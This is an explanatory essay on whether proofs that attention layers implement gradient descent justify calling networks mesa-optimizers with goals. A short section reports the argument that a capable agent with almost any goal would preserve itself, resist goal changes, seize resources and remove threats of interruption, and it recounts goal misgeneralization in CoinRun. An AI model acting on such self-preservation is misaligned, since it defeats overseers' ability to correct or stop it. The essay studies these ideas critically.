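# When does showing that a computation is equivalent to optimization justify attributing goals to a neural network?

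## The inference from optimization to goals

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends mostly on a large set of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Its developers find those numbers by optimization, in which an automatic procedure adjusts them repeatedly so that the program scores better on some measure. Since the early 2020s, several groups of researchers have argued that optimization can also happen inside the finished network, in the sense that parts of it can compute the same thing as an optimization algorithm while the network runs with its numbers fixed. Some readers conclude that the network is itself an optimizer and therefore has a goal. This inference has several gaps, and explaining them requires some vocabulary from machine learning.

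### Weights, activations and training

The adjustable numbers are the network's weights, which are arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the unit's activation, which the next layer takes as input. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, writes this step as x′ = f(Wx), where x is the list of incoming activations, W the table of weights and f the simple function. Hanada shows that without f, two layers are equivalent to one, because multiplying and adding twice gives the same result as doing it once with different weights.

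A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. A trained network uses the same weights in every forward pass but recomputes its activations from the input each time.

An objective is a function that gives each candidate a score. When lower scores are better, the usual word is loss. In training, the candidates are settings of the weights, and the loss measures how far the network's outputs fall from the right ones on a body of example data. Gradient descent is an algorithm for lowering it. Hanada compares it to looking for the lowest point of a landscape in the dark with the help of a ball: put the ball down, let it roll a little, stop it, and repeat. In symbols,

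new w = w − ε × (slope of the loss at w),

where w is a weight and ε, the learning rate, is a small positive number.

Suppose a network has a single weight w and turns the input 2 into the output 2w, and the right output is 6. Let the loss be half the squared error. At w = 1, the output is 2, the loss is 8, and the slope of the loss is −8. A learning rate of 0.1 therefore moves the weight to 1.8, and the loss falls to 2.88. A second step brings w to 2.28 and the loss to about 1.04, and further steps approach w = 3. The steps have to be small because a learning rate of 0.6 would have moved w from 1 to 5.8 and raised the loss to 15.68. Gradient descent uses only the local slope, so on a bumpier loss it can also settle in a minimum that is not the lowest.

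### Attention and learning from the prompt

Current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer represents each piece of a text (roughly, each word) as a list of numbers, and its attention layers move information between the pieces. At each position, an attention layer multiplies the list by each of three tables of trained weights, producing three new lists called the query, the key and the value. Loosely, the query describes what kind of information is relevant at that position, the key describes what kind of information the position holds, and the value is the information itself.

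To produce the output at one position, the layer multiplies that position's query, entry by entry, with the key at each position it may draw on, and adds up the products for each key. In a model that generates text, the positions it may draw on are the current one and the earlier ones. The sum is large when query and key match. The softmax function then turns the sums into positive shares that add up to one, and the output is the total of the values, each multiplied by its share.

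Hanada gives an invented example about the discovery of the structure of DNA. In a text that names Crick, Watson and Wilkins, the output at "Crick" might blend the values of those three names with shares of 0.34, 0.31 and 0.20. If the text also names Rosalind Franklin, her value enters with a share of 0.17 and adds an association with sexism in science. The three tables of weights are the same in both cases, and only the shares change with the text. A shortcut also adds each layer's input to its output, so each layer in effect adds a correction to the numbers it receives, and a stack of layers adds one correction after another.

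A network with fixed weights can therefore treat the same word differently depending on the surrounding text. This makes in-context learning possible, in which a network improves at a task using examples in its input. Hanada describes how GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, received three clumsy English sentences, each with a corrected version, and then a fourth without one. It corrected the fourth, changing "in another project" to "on another project", without any change to its weights. How in-context learning works is still debated. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists gradient descent inside the network as one of several explanations. Another explanation is that the model infers the task from the examples, and a third is that it averages over the hypotheses that fit them.

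To study the mechanism, researchers often replace the sentences with numbers. They might give a small transformer the pairs (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 7), followed by the number 4, and train it to predict the number that goes with 4. One good way to do this is to fit a line to the pairs, which gradient descent can do, and read off the line's value at 4.

This makes it easy to confuse two processes. Training changes the weights over a great many prompts, and its loss measures how badly a given set of weights performs. The process that some researchers describe inside the network would take place within one forward pass and change only activations. It would lower a different loss, the error of a candidate line on the three pairs in this prompt. This second loss is L in the argument below.

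A policy describes a system from the outside. It is a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to each input history. For a language model, Hanada writes it as the probability of each response given a prompt. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model move through a grid toward a marked square. The policy there is the probability that the model goes up, down, left or right from each square, which they estimated by counting moves. These counts don't include the reasons for the moves. A goal enters only when somebody explains or grades the moves. Arghal and colleagues graded them by comparison with an optimal policy, which is optimal only relative to reaching the marked square.

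### The argument in numbered premises

Spelled out, the inference from optimization to goals has three premises.

1. The network's computation is equivalent to optimizing L.
2. Whatever is equivalent to optimizing L optimizes L.
3. Whatever optimizes L has L as its goal.

Conclusion: the network has the goal L.

Anyone who accepts all three premises has to accept the conclusion. People often go further and infer that the network, having the goal L, will pursue L in new situations, including ones unlike anything in its training.

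Hardly anyone writes the argument out like this. It is usually left implicit in a word such as "mesa-optimizer", which means a trained model that is itself an optimizer. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) showed that a simplified attention layer can perform one step of gradient descent on a linear regression problem. It concluded that trained transformers "become mesa-optimizers", meaning that they learn models by gradient descent in their forward pass. That claim covers premises 1 and 2 but not premise 3. A forum post about the result, *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, quotes one commenter, davidad, who saw it as "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice", and another, nostalgebraist, who thought that calling such a thing an optimizer was vacuous.

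The literature on AI risk uses the same word in a stronger sense. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Institutional AI* that sufficiently capable models can acquire internal goals that diverge from what their developers specified. They name mesa-optimization as one of two mechanisms behind this, and describe it as an internal procedure that ranks actions by criteria learned in training. They cite the papers on in-context gradient descent among the works that developed the hypothesis. They thus use results about networks that fit lines to pairs of numbers to support a claim about networks that rank actions and have goals of their own. Their thesis does not depend on these results, however. They regard experiments on agents that pursue the wrong goal outside their training conditions as the most direct evidence.

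### A calculator, a stream and a chess program

Mathematicians can prove equivalences, but premise 1 is ambiguous because a computation can be equivalent to optimization in its answers without being equivalent in its steps. For example, Texas Instruments makes a pocket calculator with a function that fits y = ax + b to a set of data points by least squares, which means finding the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared errors. For the pairs (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 7), the answer is y = 2.5x − 1. Gradient descent on the squared error would approach that line over many steps. A formula gives the line directly. You take the averages of the x's and the y's, which are 2 and 4, do a few multiplications and one division to get the slope, and subtract to get the intercept. This calculation never compares two candidate lines, so it is equivalent to optimizing the squared error only in its answers.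 Anyone who asserts premise 1 of a network therefore needs to say which sense they mean, and evidence for one sense may not be evidence for the other.

Premise 2 needs a reason why matching an optimizer is enough to make something an optimizer, and the match alone does not provide one. Rainwater, for example, runs down a hillside in roughly the steepest direction, so its path resembles gradient descent with height as the loss. Hanada's ball in the dark relies on the same resemblance. Even if the match were perfect, people would disagree about whether the water optimizes its height. Some are content to say that it does, while others consider this a misuse of the word because gravity and the ground alone determine where the water goes. The stream often ends in a pond halfway down, with a deeper valley just over the ridge, but this does not settle the dispute because gradient descent gets stuck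 in the same way.

There is little doubt that a chess program optimizes. A simple one generates the legal moves, looks some way ahead from each, scores the resulting positions (for example, nine points for a queen and one for a pawn), and plays the move that leads to the best score. Under Premise 3, the score is therefore its goal. But a goal, in the sense that matters here, is an outcome in the world that a system's behavior is directed at, and the score is a number the program computes from a description of a board. Opponents will say that the program wants to win or to take their queen, and they predict its moves quite well by thinking of it this way. However, winning is not the quantity it computes, and a player who wanted to win might also hope for a weaker opponent or object to being switched off, whereas the program only ranks legal moves. Perhaps ranking moves is enough for a modest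 kind of goal, but we need a definition of "has L as its goal" before we can tell whether it follows from "optimizes L".

The same program shows how the inference from optimization to goals can go wrong. In one variant of chess, the first player to lose all their pieces wins. If the program plays this variant with its old scoring, it will keep guarding its queen and lose. Someone could have predicted this by attributing to the program the goal of collecting material, but not by attributing to it the goal of winning. In ordinary chess, the two attributions almost always predict the same moves.

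### What a goal would license

The difference matters in practice because people attribute goals in order to predict behavior. Arghal and colleagues give this as their reason for studying the question, and add that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to systems that act. If a system has a certain goal, we can predict something about how it will behave in circumstances where nobody has observed it. For example, it will look for another route if its usual one is blocked. A mathematical identity also supports predictions, but only for the inputs where it holds. The least-squares formula implies that the calculator will return the best-fitting line for any list of points that determines one, but it implies nothing about what the calculator will do if someone covers its keys.

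A goal attribution can look reasonable and still be badly wrong, as in an experiment that Pierucci and colleagues recount. Researchers trained agents in the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin always lay at the right-hand end. The agents learned to reach it, and "get the coin" would have been a fair summary of their behavior. When the researchers then placed the coin at random, the agents still cleared the obstacles skillfully but ran past the coin to the end of the level.

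The largest predictions concern systems far more capable than these. Pierucci and colleagues repeat a well-known argument that almost any goal gives a capable agent reason to preserve itself, keep its goal unchanged and acquire resources. On this argument, even an agent whose only goal is to compute digits of π would have a use for unlimited hardware and a reason to remove anything that threatened to interrupt it. The argument assumes that the agent has a goal and can plan for it. If premises 1 to 3 are true, a proof about one attention layer establishes the goal, but not the ability to plan. If any of those premises is false, other evidence is needed to establish the goal as well.

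## How an attention layer can compute a step of gradient descent

The best-known equivalence between a network and an optimizer is between a simplified attention layer and one step of gradient descent on the small number-pair task described above. The proof is short enough to check by hand. Experiments have given mixed evidence on whether training produces such layers.

### One step, seen from the prediction

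Suppose the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3), followed by the number 3. The candidate models are lines through the origin, y = wx, so there is only one number to fit. (The pocket calculator also fitted an intercept, and leaving it out keeps the sums short.) The loss is half the squared error, added up over the examples:

L(w) = ½(w × 1 − 2)² + ½(w × 2 − 3)²

For any set of examples, the slope of this loss is the sum of (w xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ, where xᵢ is the input of an example and yᵢ its target. Each example contributes its current error times its input. One step of gradient descent from a starting weight w₀, with learning rate ε, therefore gives

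w₁ = w₀ + ε × sum of (yᵢ − w₀xᵢ) xᵢ.

But the task is to predict the number that goes with a new input q, and for that we need w₁q rather than w₁ itself. Multiplying everything by q gives

w₁q = w₀q + ε × sum of (yᵢ − w₀xᵢ)(xᵢq).

The new prediction is the old one plus a weighted sum over the examples. The terms in the sum are the errors that the old line still makes, and the weight on each is the product of that example's input with the new input. If the starting weight is 0, the errors are just the targets:

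w₁q = ε × sum of yᵢ(xᵢq).

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes this as a similarity-weighted aggregation over the prompt. When the inputs are lists of numbers, xᵢq is the same sum of products that an attention layer computes from a key and a query.

In the example, the weight w starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. The slope of the loss is −(2 × 1 + 3 × 2) = −8, so the step moves w to 0.8, and the prediction for an input of 3 is 2.4.

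Linear attention reaches the same result differently. It leaves out the softmax and uses the products of the query and keys directly as weights. Each example's input is its key and its target is its value, while the new input is the query. The products are 3 × 1 = 3 and 3 × 2 = 6. The weighted sum of the values is 3 × 2 + 6 × 3 = 24, and multiplying by 0.1 gives 2.4.

Both calculations multiply and add the same numbers, but in a different order. Gradient descent combines the inputs with the targets to get the new weight, 0.8, and only then uses the query. Attention starts with the query, so 0.8 never appears among its intermediate results. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) calls the match natural because attention multiplies its inputs together, and gradient descent on a linear regression needs such products.

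With a softmax, the layer's output would no longer match the gradient descent step. The softmax would turn 3 and 6 into weights of about 0.05 and 0.95, giving an output of 2.95. Because softmax attention averages the values, its output before any rescaling would lie between 2 and 3 for any query.

The prediction of 2.4 is also poor. The best line through the origin has slope 8/5 = 1.6 and predicts 4.8. Here 8 is the sum of input times target, and 5 is the sum of the squared inputs. More steps of gradient descent would bring the prediction closer to 4.8, with 3.6 after the second step and 4.2 after the third. A learning rate of 1/5 = 0.2 would have reached 4.8 in one step. But the ideal learning rate depends on the inputs in the prompt, and this kind of layer has a learning rate already fixed in its weights before it processes the prompt.

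### The weights that do it

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, the researchers wrote down the weights explicitly. Every position in the prompt holds an input together with its target, as a single list (x, y). The last position holds the new input and a placeholder. The tables of weights then do the following, where W₀ is the starting weight (or table of weights, if inputs and targets are lists) and N is the number of examples:

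- query and key: turn (x, y) into (x, 0)
- value: turn (x, y) into (0, W₀x − y)
- output: multiply the result by ε/N

The output table is a fourth table of trained weights, applied to the weighted sum before the shortcut adds the result to the layer's input. The paper divides by N because it averages the loss over the examples instead of summing it, so its learning rate would have to be 0.2 to match the 0.1 used here.

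With W₀ = 0, the two examples have the values −2 and −3, and the layer adds −2.4 to the placeholder, which starts at 0. Flipping the sign gives the prediction, 2.4. The same layer also changes the examples, from (1, 2) to (1, 1.2) and from (2, 3) to (2, 1.4). The new targets are the residuals from a line with slope 0.8. A second layer with the same weights fits these residuals. It computes 1 × 1.2 + 2 × 1.4 = 4, multiplies this by 0.1 and by the query 3, and subtracts the result from the last position, which goes from −2.4 to −3.6, just as it would in a second step of gradient descent. The sums leave out the last position so that the placeholder doesn't count as an example. A stack of such layers therefore carries out gradient descent by changing the data, and no activation has to store the slope of the line.

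The construction assumes that the attention is linear, that each input shares a position with its target, that the model being fitted is linear, and that the loss is the squared error. None of these assumptions holds as it stands for an ordinary language model. The researchers relaxed some of them. If an ordinary layer first transforms the inputs, the attention layer can fit curves by fitting a linear model to the transformed inputs, which they tested on sine waves. They also showed that when inputs and targets arrive at separate positions, an extra attention layer can bring them together.

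The algebra also leaves open which loss the layer is lowering. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) derives linear attention from a loss other than the squared error, taken from a classical model of associative memory. For a single weight, this loss is −yᵢwxᵢ for each example, and its slope is −yᵢxᵢ whatever the value of w. A step on the first example moves w from 0 to 0.2, and a step on the second moves it to 0.8. So the layer that takes one step on the squared error also takes two steps on a loss that has no minimum and keeps falling as w grows. The two descriptions give different results only when there is a second layer. Under the squared error, that layer must work on the leftovers 1.2 and 1.4, as it does in the example, whereas under the other loss it would add the same amount again. The 2022 paper similarly points out that a single layer starting from zero can be described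 equally well as kernel smoothing, an old statistical method that predicts by weighting known targets by similarity. The researchers preferred gradient descent because it also covers deeper networks.

### Do trained layers look like this?

The construction proves that suitable weights exist. To test whether training finds them, the researchers trained a single linear attention layer on a stream of made-up regression problems. Each problem had ten examples, with ten numbers in each input and one in each target. A linear rule, drawn at random for each problem, determined the targets without noise. For comparison, the researchers gave the constructed layer the learning rate that worked best across 10,000 problems.

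For one layer on this task, the trained layer matched the constructed one about as closely as one could hope. On new problems, the two made almost the same predictions and responded almost identically to small changes in the query. The researchers noted that different algorithms could produce such similar outputs, so they also compared the weights. After they corrected for an arbitrary scaling factor, the trained weights visibly showed the constructed pattern, and a layer with the average of both sets of weights had the same loss as either. When the inputs were larger than in training, the loss of both layers rose steeply, because a learning rate suited to small inputs is too big for large ones.

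Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) gave a mathematical reason for this in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*. They proved that the best possible weights for a single linear layer, on random regression problems with normally distributed inputs, perform one step of preconditioned gradient descent. Preconditioning makes the step size differ by direction, depending here on how the inputs usually vary. If they vary equally in all directions, the best weights match the 2022 construction up to scaling. For prompts with two examples whose inputs are single numbers from a standard normal distribution, their formula gives a learning rate of 1/4. This rate is the best compromise over all such prompts, but on the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3) the step overshoots and the prediction is 6.

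Deeper networks matched less neatly. Linear transformers with two or five layers had lower losses than two or five steps of plain gradient descent, so they must have been doing something else. The researchers found that a variant they named GD++ described them much better. The difficulty it addresses is that a loss over several weights can be steep in some directions and shallow in others. A learning rate small enough for the steep directions makes slow progress in the shallow ones. In GD++, each layer takes its gradient step and also transforms the inputs:

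new x = x − γ × XXᵀx,

where X is the table of all inputs in the prompt and γ is a small number. This shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most, which evens out the loss for the next step.

GD++ reproduced the behavior of a two-layer network that used the same weights in both layers, and averaging the trained and constructed weights again left the loss unchanged. Matching a network with five separately trained layers required tuning a learning rate and a γ for each layer, ten numbers in all. The predictions then agreed almost perfectly, but averaging the weights raised the loss.

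GD++ was adopted after plain gradient descent had failed to fit, so its success may only show that a flexible enough variant would fit anything. Ahn and colleagues provide some independent support for GD++. They derived it as a stationary point of the training loss, where the slope is zero in every direction, for inputs that vary equally in all directions. They also trained three-layer networks on inputs that varied unequally, and the weights converged to the preconditioned algorithm that the theory described. The distance they measured between the weights and plain gradient descent did not shrink during training.

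The softmax weakened the match with gradient descent, as the example with 2.95 suggests. A single softmax layer with one attention head (one set of query, key and value tables) did not reach the loss of one gradient step. Two heads came much closer. The softmax uses the exponential function, which is roughly 1 + z for small z. Linear attention needs only the z, so a second head helps by subtracting the 1. In the trained weights, two heads did cancel each other in this way. Layer normalization, a standard component that rescales the activations at each position, also weakened the match.

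*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025) later found that training a softmax layer with one head produced a kernel smoother instead of a gradient step. With two or more, the heads split into a positive and a negative group, and together they approximated one step of "debiased" gradient descent, which corrects for the averages of the examples. These layers also worked on longer prompts than they had seen in training, whereas linear attention needs a correction for prompt length. Linear attention adds up contributions, so writing the two examples in our prompt three times over would triple its output to 7.2, although the best line would stay the same. The softmax makes this correction automatically. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) proves that, as prompts get very long, a softmax layer trained on this regression task approaches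 the performance of the best linear layer.

A transformer can also learn methods other than gradient descent for this task. In *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, Hagiwara (2026) constructed a network that approximates the least-squares formula directly, using layer normalization to perform the division. When Hagiwara trained a network to output the least-squares answer, with a penalty that favored small weights, the network mainly used this method. Hagiwara also considers it unclear, in general, whether training produces the gradient-descent constructions in the literature.

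### From pairs of numbers to next-token prediction

Another limitation of the 2022 experiments is that the networks were trained specifically to solve regression problems from examples. Language models are trained to predict the next token (a piece of text), and in-context learning appears as a by-product. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) came closer to that situation in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* by training networks to predict the next element of a sequence, although the elements were lists of numbers, not words. In each sequence, a new randomly chosen linear rule, plus some noise, turned each element into the next, so a network could not memorize the rule and had to work it out from the sequence.

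The inner loss that they proposed treats each element as an input and its successor as the target:

Lₜ(Φ) = sum of ½‖sₖ₊₁ − Φsₖ‖² over all k from 1 to t − 1.

Here sₖ is the k-th element, t is the current position, and Φ is a candidate rule. The double bars mean the length of a vector, so the loss is again half the squared error, summed over the sequence so far. For the invented sequence 1, 2, 4, the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the query is 4. One gradient step from zero with a learning rate of 0.1 gives a multiplier of 1, which predicts 4. The best multiplier, 2, predicts 8.

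An attention layer can take this step only if each position holds both an element and its predecessor, but the network receives them one at a time. The theory therefore predicts that an early layer brings them together, and the researchers found that one did. They trained probes, small linear models that read a chosen quantity from a network's activations, on the output of the first attention layer. At position 50, the probes recovered element 49 almost perfectly but did much worse on earlier elements. In a harder task, where each element revealed only part of the underlying state, one predecessor is not enough, and the probes could recover several. The first layer also relied on the softmax, which is good at copying, but the later layers did not. When the researchers replaced any one of the later layers with a linear layer trained to imitate it, the network performed almost as well as before,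 provided that each element was a long enough list of numbers.

For networks with a single linear layer, the trained weights again carried out one gradient step almost exactly. With six layers, the trained tables consisted of blocks, each close to a multiple of the identity table, which leaves a list unchanged. Replacing every block with its average multiple reduced the description of an attention head from 3,200 numbers to 16, with almost no effect on the loss. This is strong evidence that training had produced something simple and regular. But the researchers acknowledge that the compressed formula is hard to interpret and that they could not match it exactly to the algorithm they had in mind.

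That algorithm does more than stack gradient steps, which would be slow and biased when each position can see only what came before it. The first example shows the alternative. The least-squares prediction is (8/5) × 3, which equals 8 × (3/5). A network can therefore work on the query first, turning 3 into 3/5, and then take a single gradient step with a learning rate of 1, which multiplies by 8. Linear attention cannot divide, but it can approach 3/5 by repeatedly multiplying and adding. Starting from u = 0, the rule "add 0.1 × (3 − 5u) to u" gives 0.3, 0.45 and 0.525, approaching 0.6. Multiplying these by 8 gives 2.4, 3.6 and 4.2, which are also the predictions after one, two and three steps of gradient descent on the line, so in this example we cannot distinguish the two procedures from their predictions alone.

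To look for traces of the algorithm, the researchers used two more kinds of probe. They tried to read the next element of the sequence from each layer with one, and the transformed query, the counterpart of 3/5, with the other. Both probes did better in later layers and when more of the sequence was available. The result for the transformed query is stronger evidence of the algorithm, because that quantity is specific to this family of algorithms, while the next element should become easier to read in any network that gradually improves its prediction. However, a successful probe cannot show that later layers use what it reads.

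The last comparison used whole transformers, including softmax and layer normalization. The error in predicting the next element falls as a sequence goes on. In transformers with three and seven layers, it fell almost exactly as it did with three and seven steps of the proposed algorithm. The agreement is more impressive because the researchers had tuned the algorithm to predict well, not to imitate the networks. However, the agreement is only between average errors. The networks were also not trained on text, and experiments on pretrained language models need to be considered separately.

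Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, studied one linear attention layer trained on next-element prediction from a convenient set of initial weights. They proved that training leads to one step of gradient descent if, for instance, the numbers in the first element of each sequence are independent and average zero. Even then the layer may predict badly, because one step is not enough to recover the rule behind the sequence when the first element comes from a standard normal distribution. Without conditions of this kind on the data or the weights, training does not lead to plain gradient descent in general.

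In one of the 2023 experiments, the researchers tested the trained transformers on a different task, ordinary regression problems written as input, target, input, target and so on. The predictions improved with more examples but remained worse than they could have been, because the first layer still joined every element to its predecessor. Our prompt would read 1, 2, 2, 3, 3. The network would take from it the intended examples (1, 2) and (2, 3), but also (2, 2) and (3, 3), which pair a target with the next input. The best line through all four predicts 3.5 instead of 4.8. Inserting a specially trained separator between the examples helped considerably. So the inner loss learned in training stayed the same when the task changed, even though a different loss would have suited the new task better.

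### The mesa-layer and its name

If trained transformers approximate least squares over many layers, a layer that computes it directly should do better. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues built one in the same 2023 paper and called it the mesa-layer. It uses keys, values and queries as linear attention does, but it finds the linear map that best predicts the values from the keys seen so far, with a small penalty on large weights, and applies that map to the query. Without the penalty, it would output 4.8 in our example. In their tests, a network with one softmax layer for the copying and one mesa-layer for the fitting outperformed all the deeper transformers.

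*Preconditioned DeltaNet* (2026) distinguishes linear attention from several later designs in the same family by how they treat the regression problem. Linear attention takes one gradient step on all the examples together. DeltaNet takes one step per example, updating the line after each one. With the same learning rate, this gives 2.16 in our example. The mesa-layer solves the problem exactly.

The first version of the mesa-layer had to process a sequence one element at a time, which made it too slow to train at scale. *MesaNet* removed this obstacle by using an iterative solver inside the layer. The solver repeats its calculation until the error is small enough, so it does more work on some inputs than on others. In language models with up to a billion weights, the new layer predicted text at least as well as standard attention, though standard transformers were still better at recalling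 details from the prompt.

This layer contains an optimization algorithm by design, and the algorithm is visible in the program code. The 2023 paper reserves the term "mesa-optimizer" for optimizers learned in training, following Hubinger and colleagues, who introduced the term in 2019. It applies the term to the mechanism in the trained transformers to stress that this was "acquired through training, as opposed to being inherent to the model". By that criterion, the mesa-layer is not a mesa-optimizer, despite its name, because training determines only which keys and values its built-in solver has to fit. The criterion concerns where an algorithm comes from. It does not specify what makes an algorithm an optimizer, and it does not mention goals.

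## What "equivalent to an optimizer" can mean

Premise 1 is that a network's computation is equivalent to optimizing L. The evidence so far consists of weights set by hand, matching predictions, averaged weights that work as well as the originals, and probes. These support claims of different strengths, so it helps to name each claim.

1. Existence: some setting of the weights makes the network carry out the algorithm.
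2. Output match: with its trained weights, the network gives the same outputs as the algorithm on inputs like those in training.
3. Extended match: the two also agree on unfamiliar inputs, and their outputs respond in the same way to small changes in the input.
4. Mechanistic match: states inside the network correspond to steps of the algorithm, and altering one of these states changes the output as the algorithm predicts.
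5. Rewriting: somebody can write the network's computation in the form of the algorithm, whatever the weights are.

### Two programs that add

Two programs can compute the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n in different ways. One uses a loop that starts with a total of 0, adds n, then n − 1, and so on, stopping when the next number would be less than 1. For n = 4, the total goes 4, 7, 9, 10. The other program uses the formula n(n + 1)/2, so it computes 4 × 5 = 20 and halves it to get 10. The outputs match for every positive whole number n.

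An existence claim about a computer would be that it can run the loop, which is true, but the same computer can also run the formula.

The loop and the formula give different outputs on unfamiliar inputs. For n = 2.5, the loop gives 2.5 + 1.5 = 4 and the formula gives 4.375. Raising n to 2.6 adds 0.2 to the loop's output and about 0.3 to the formula's. For n = −3, the loop gives 0 and the formula gives 3. But a program that matches the loop on all these inputs need not be a loop. A longer formula, kn − k(k − 1)/2, where k is the whole part of n (or 0 if n is negative), reproduces the loop's outputs even on fractions and negative numbers.

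We can test whether a program is a loop by changing an intermediate result while it runs. For n = 6, the loop's total after two steps is 11. If we replace the corresponding total for n = 4, which is 7, with this 11, the loop then adds 2 and 1 and ends at 14. The formula program has only one intermediate result, which is 20 for n = 4 and 42 for n = 6. If we replace the 20 with 42, the program ends at 21.

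Unlike the other kinds of equivalence, rewriting works for every program. For any program that turns whole numbers into numbers, each output equals the first output plus all the differences between successive outputs up to that point. Squaring n, for example, gives the same result as adding the first n odd numbers. We could therefore describe any such program as a loop that keeps a running total, but we would learn nothing about how it works. Something similar is true of optimization, as a later section explains.

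### What existence proofs and extended tests add

The hand-written attention layer in the previous section shows that some transformer weights implement gradient descent. Other papers prove the same for rival algorithms. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives weights for a step of gradient descent and for a step of ridge regression, a relative of least squares explained below. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives a construction for a version of Newton's method, using one layer per iteration and eight more to set up the calculation and read out the answer. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) extends such proofs to logistic regression, which predicts yes-or-no outcomes. Because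 transformers can run all of these algorithms, a proof for one of them is no evidence against the others. Such a proof is mainly useful for answering people who doubt that a network of a certain size could run the algorithm at all.

The one-layer experiment in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* showed an extended match. Its sensitivity test measured how much the prediction changes when the query changes slightly, which reveals the slope of the line in use. For example, after one step of gradient descent from zero on the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3), the prediction is 0.8 times the query, so raising the query from 3 to 3.1 adds 0.08. The researchers also applied the trained layer many times in a row, although training had used it only once. The loss fell just as it did under repeated steps of gradient descent with the same damping. Together with the match between the weights, this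 makes a strong case for equivalence in that one layer.

### Four accounts of the same predictions

The case is much less clear for deeper networks. Researchers have fitted the same kind of behavior with several algorithms, partly because of the task used to test it. Fu and colleagues largely took their regression test from *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), where the targets follow a random linear rule exactly. Least squares is the best possible estimator for such prompts, so any network that has learned the task well must give nearly the same predictions as least squares, and so must any good algorithm we compare it with.

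Akyürek and colleagues found this agreement in a 16-layer transformer. They compared predictions directly, and they also fit a line to the network's answers to many queries after the same examples and compared slopes. The network matched least squares closely, and matched a single step of gradient descent or an average of the nearest examples much less well. It matched least squares even when more than one set of weights fit the examples. Suppose each input is a pair of numbers and the only example has input (1, 1) and target 2. The weights (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all fit perfectly. Least squares by convention picks the smallest weights that fit, here (1, 1), and the network's predictions followed the same convention.

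Small weights are also more likely, because the researchers drew the true weights from a normal distribution around zero. They explored this idea further by adding noise to the targets. Ridge regression deals with noise by adding a penalty, λw², to the sum of squared errors. In our example the best slope falls from 8/5 to 8/(5 + λ), so with λ = 1 the prediction for a query of 3 falls from 4.8 to 4. A Bayesian statistician would instead give each possible line a probability, update the probabilities on the examples, and average the lines' predictions, weighted by probability. But if the weights and the noise both follow normal distributions, this average is exactly the ridge prediction, with λ equal to the noise variance divided by the weight variance. Ridge regression with this λ matched the network best at every noise level the researchers tried.

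That result is impressive because the network was not given λ. But it supports "the network does ridge regression" and "the network does Bayesian inference" equally, because here they are the same function of the prompt. The best description also changed with the size of the network. On prompts without noise, one-layer networks were closest to a single step of gradient descent, though not very close. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more to least squares. So transformers may not all learn the same algorithm, even for one task.

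Fu and colleagues argued for Newton's method on the basis of speed. In our example, the least-squares slope is 8/5, and the hard part is dividing by 5. Newton's method finds 1/5 by repeatedly improving a guess m:

new m = 2m − 5m².

Starting from 0.1, Newton's method produces the guesses 0.1, 0.15, 0.1875 and 0.199. Multiplying each by 8 and by the query, 3, gives the predictions 2.4, 3.6, 4.5 and 4.78. The first four steps of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 give 2.4, 3.6, 4.2 and 4.5. In this example, Newton's four predictions match those of gradient descent after one, two, four and eight steps. We therefore can't tell from a single prediction which method produced it, but we can tell from how quickly the predictions change over successive steps.

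The researchers trained a 12-layer transformer on prompts with up to 40 examples, each with an input of 20 numbers. To measure the progress made by each layer, they trained a new readout for each one that showed what the network would predict if it stopped there. From the third layer to the ninth, each layer made about as much progress as three iterations of Newton's method. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match each layer grew exponentially, and some layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps.

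They also made the problem harder for gradient descent by giving the inputs a variance of 100 in half of the directions and 1 in the rest. The directions changed from prompt to prompt, so the network could not store in its weights a single correction that worked for every prompt. Gradient descent now needed about 2,000 steps, while the 12-layer network still did about as well as 21 iterations of Newton's method.

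This is like timing the two adding programs. A machine that sums the numbers up to a million in three operations cannot be running the loop, and the 12-layer network likewise cannot be taking one plain gradient step per layer. But the network's speed does not show that it uses Newton's method specifically, because BFGS, which builds up an estimate of the loss's curvature as it goes, kept pace with the network too. Fu and colleagues conclude only that the network approximates some second-order method, meaning one that uses curvature as well as slope.

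They also mention later work in which a variant of gradient descent mimicked Newton's method, and GD++, the variant from the previous section, also corrects for curvature. So the dispute between gradient descent and Newton's method is partly about which algorithms count as gradient descent. *Context Collapse* provides another borderline case. It proves that a two-layer linear transformer with the same weights in both layers and two numbers in each input, when given the best weights, takes steps in a direction rotated away from the gradient once prompts have 15 or more examples.

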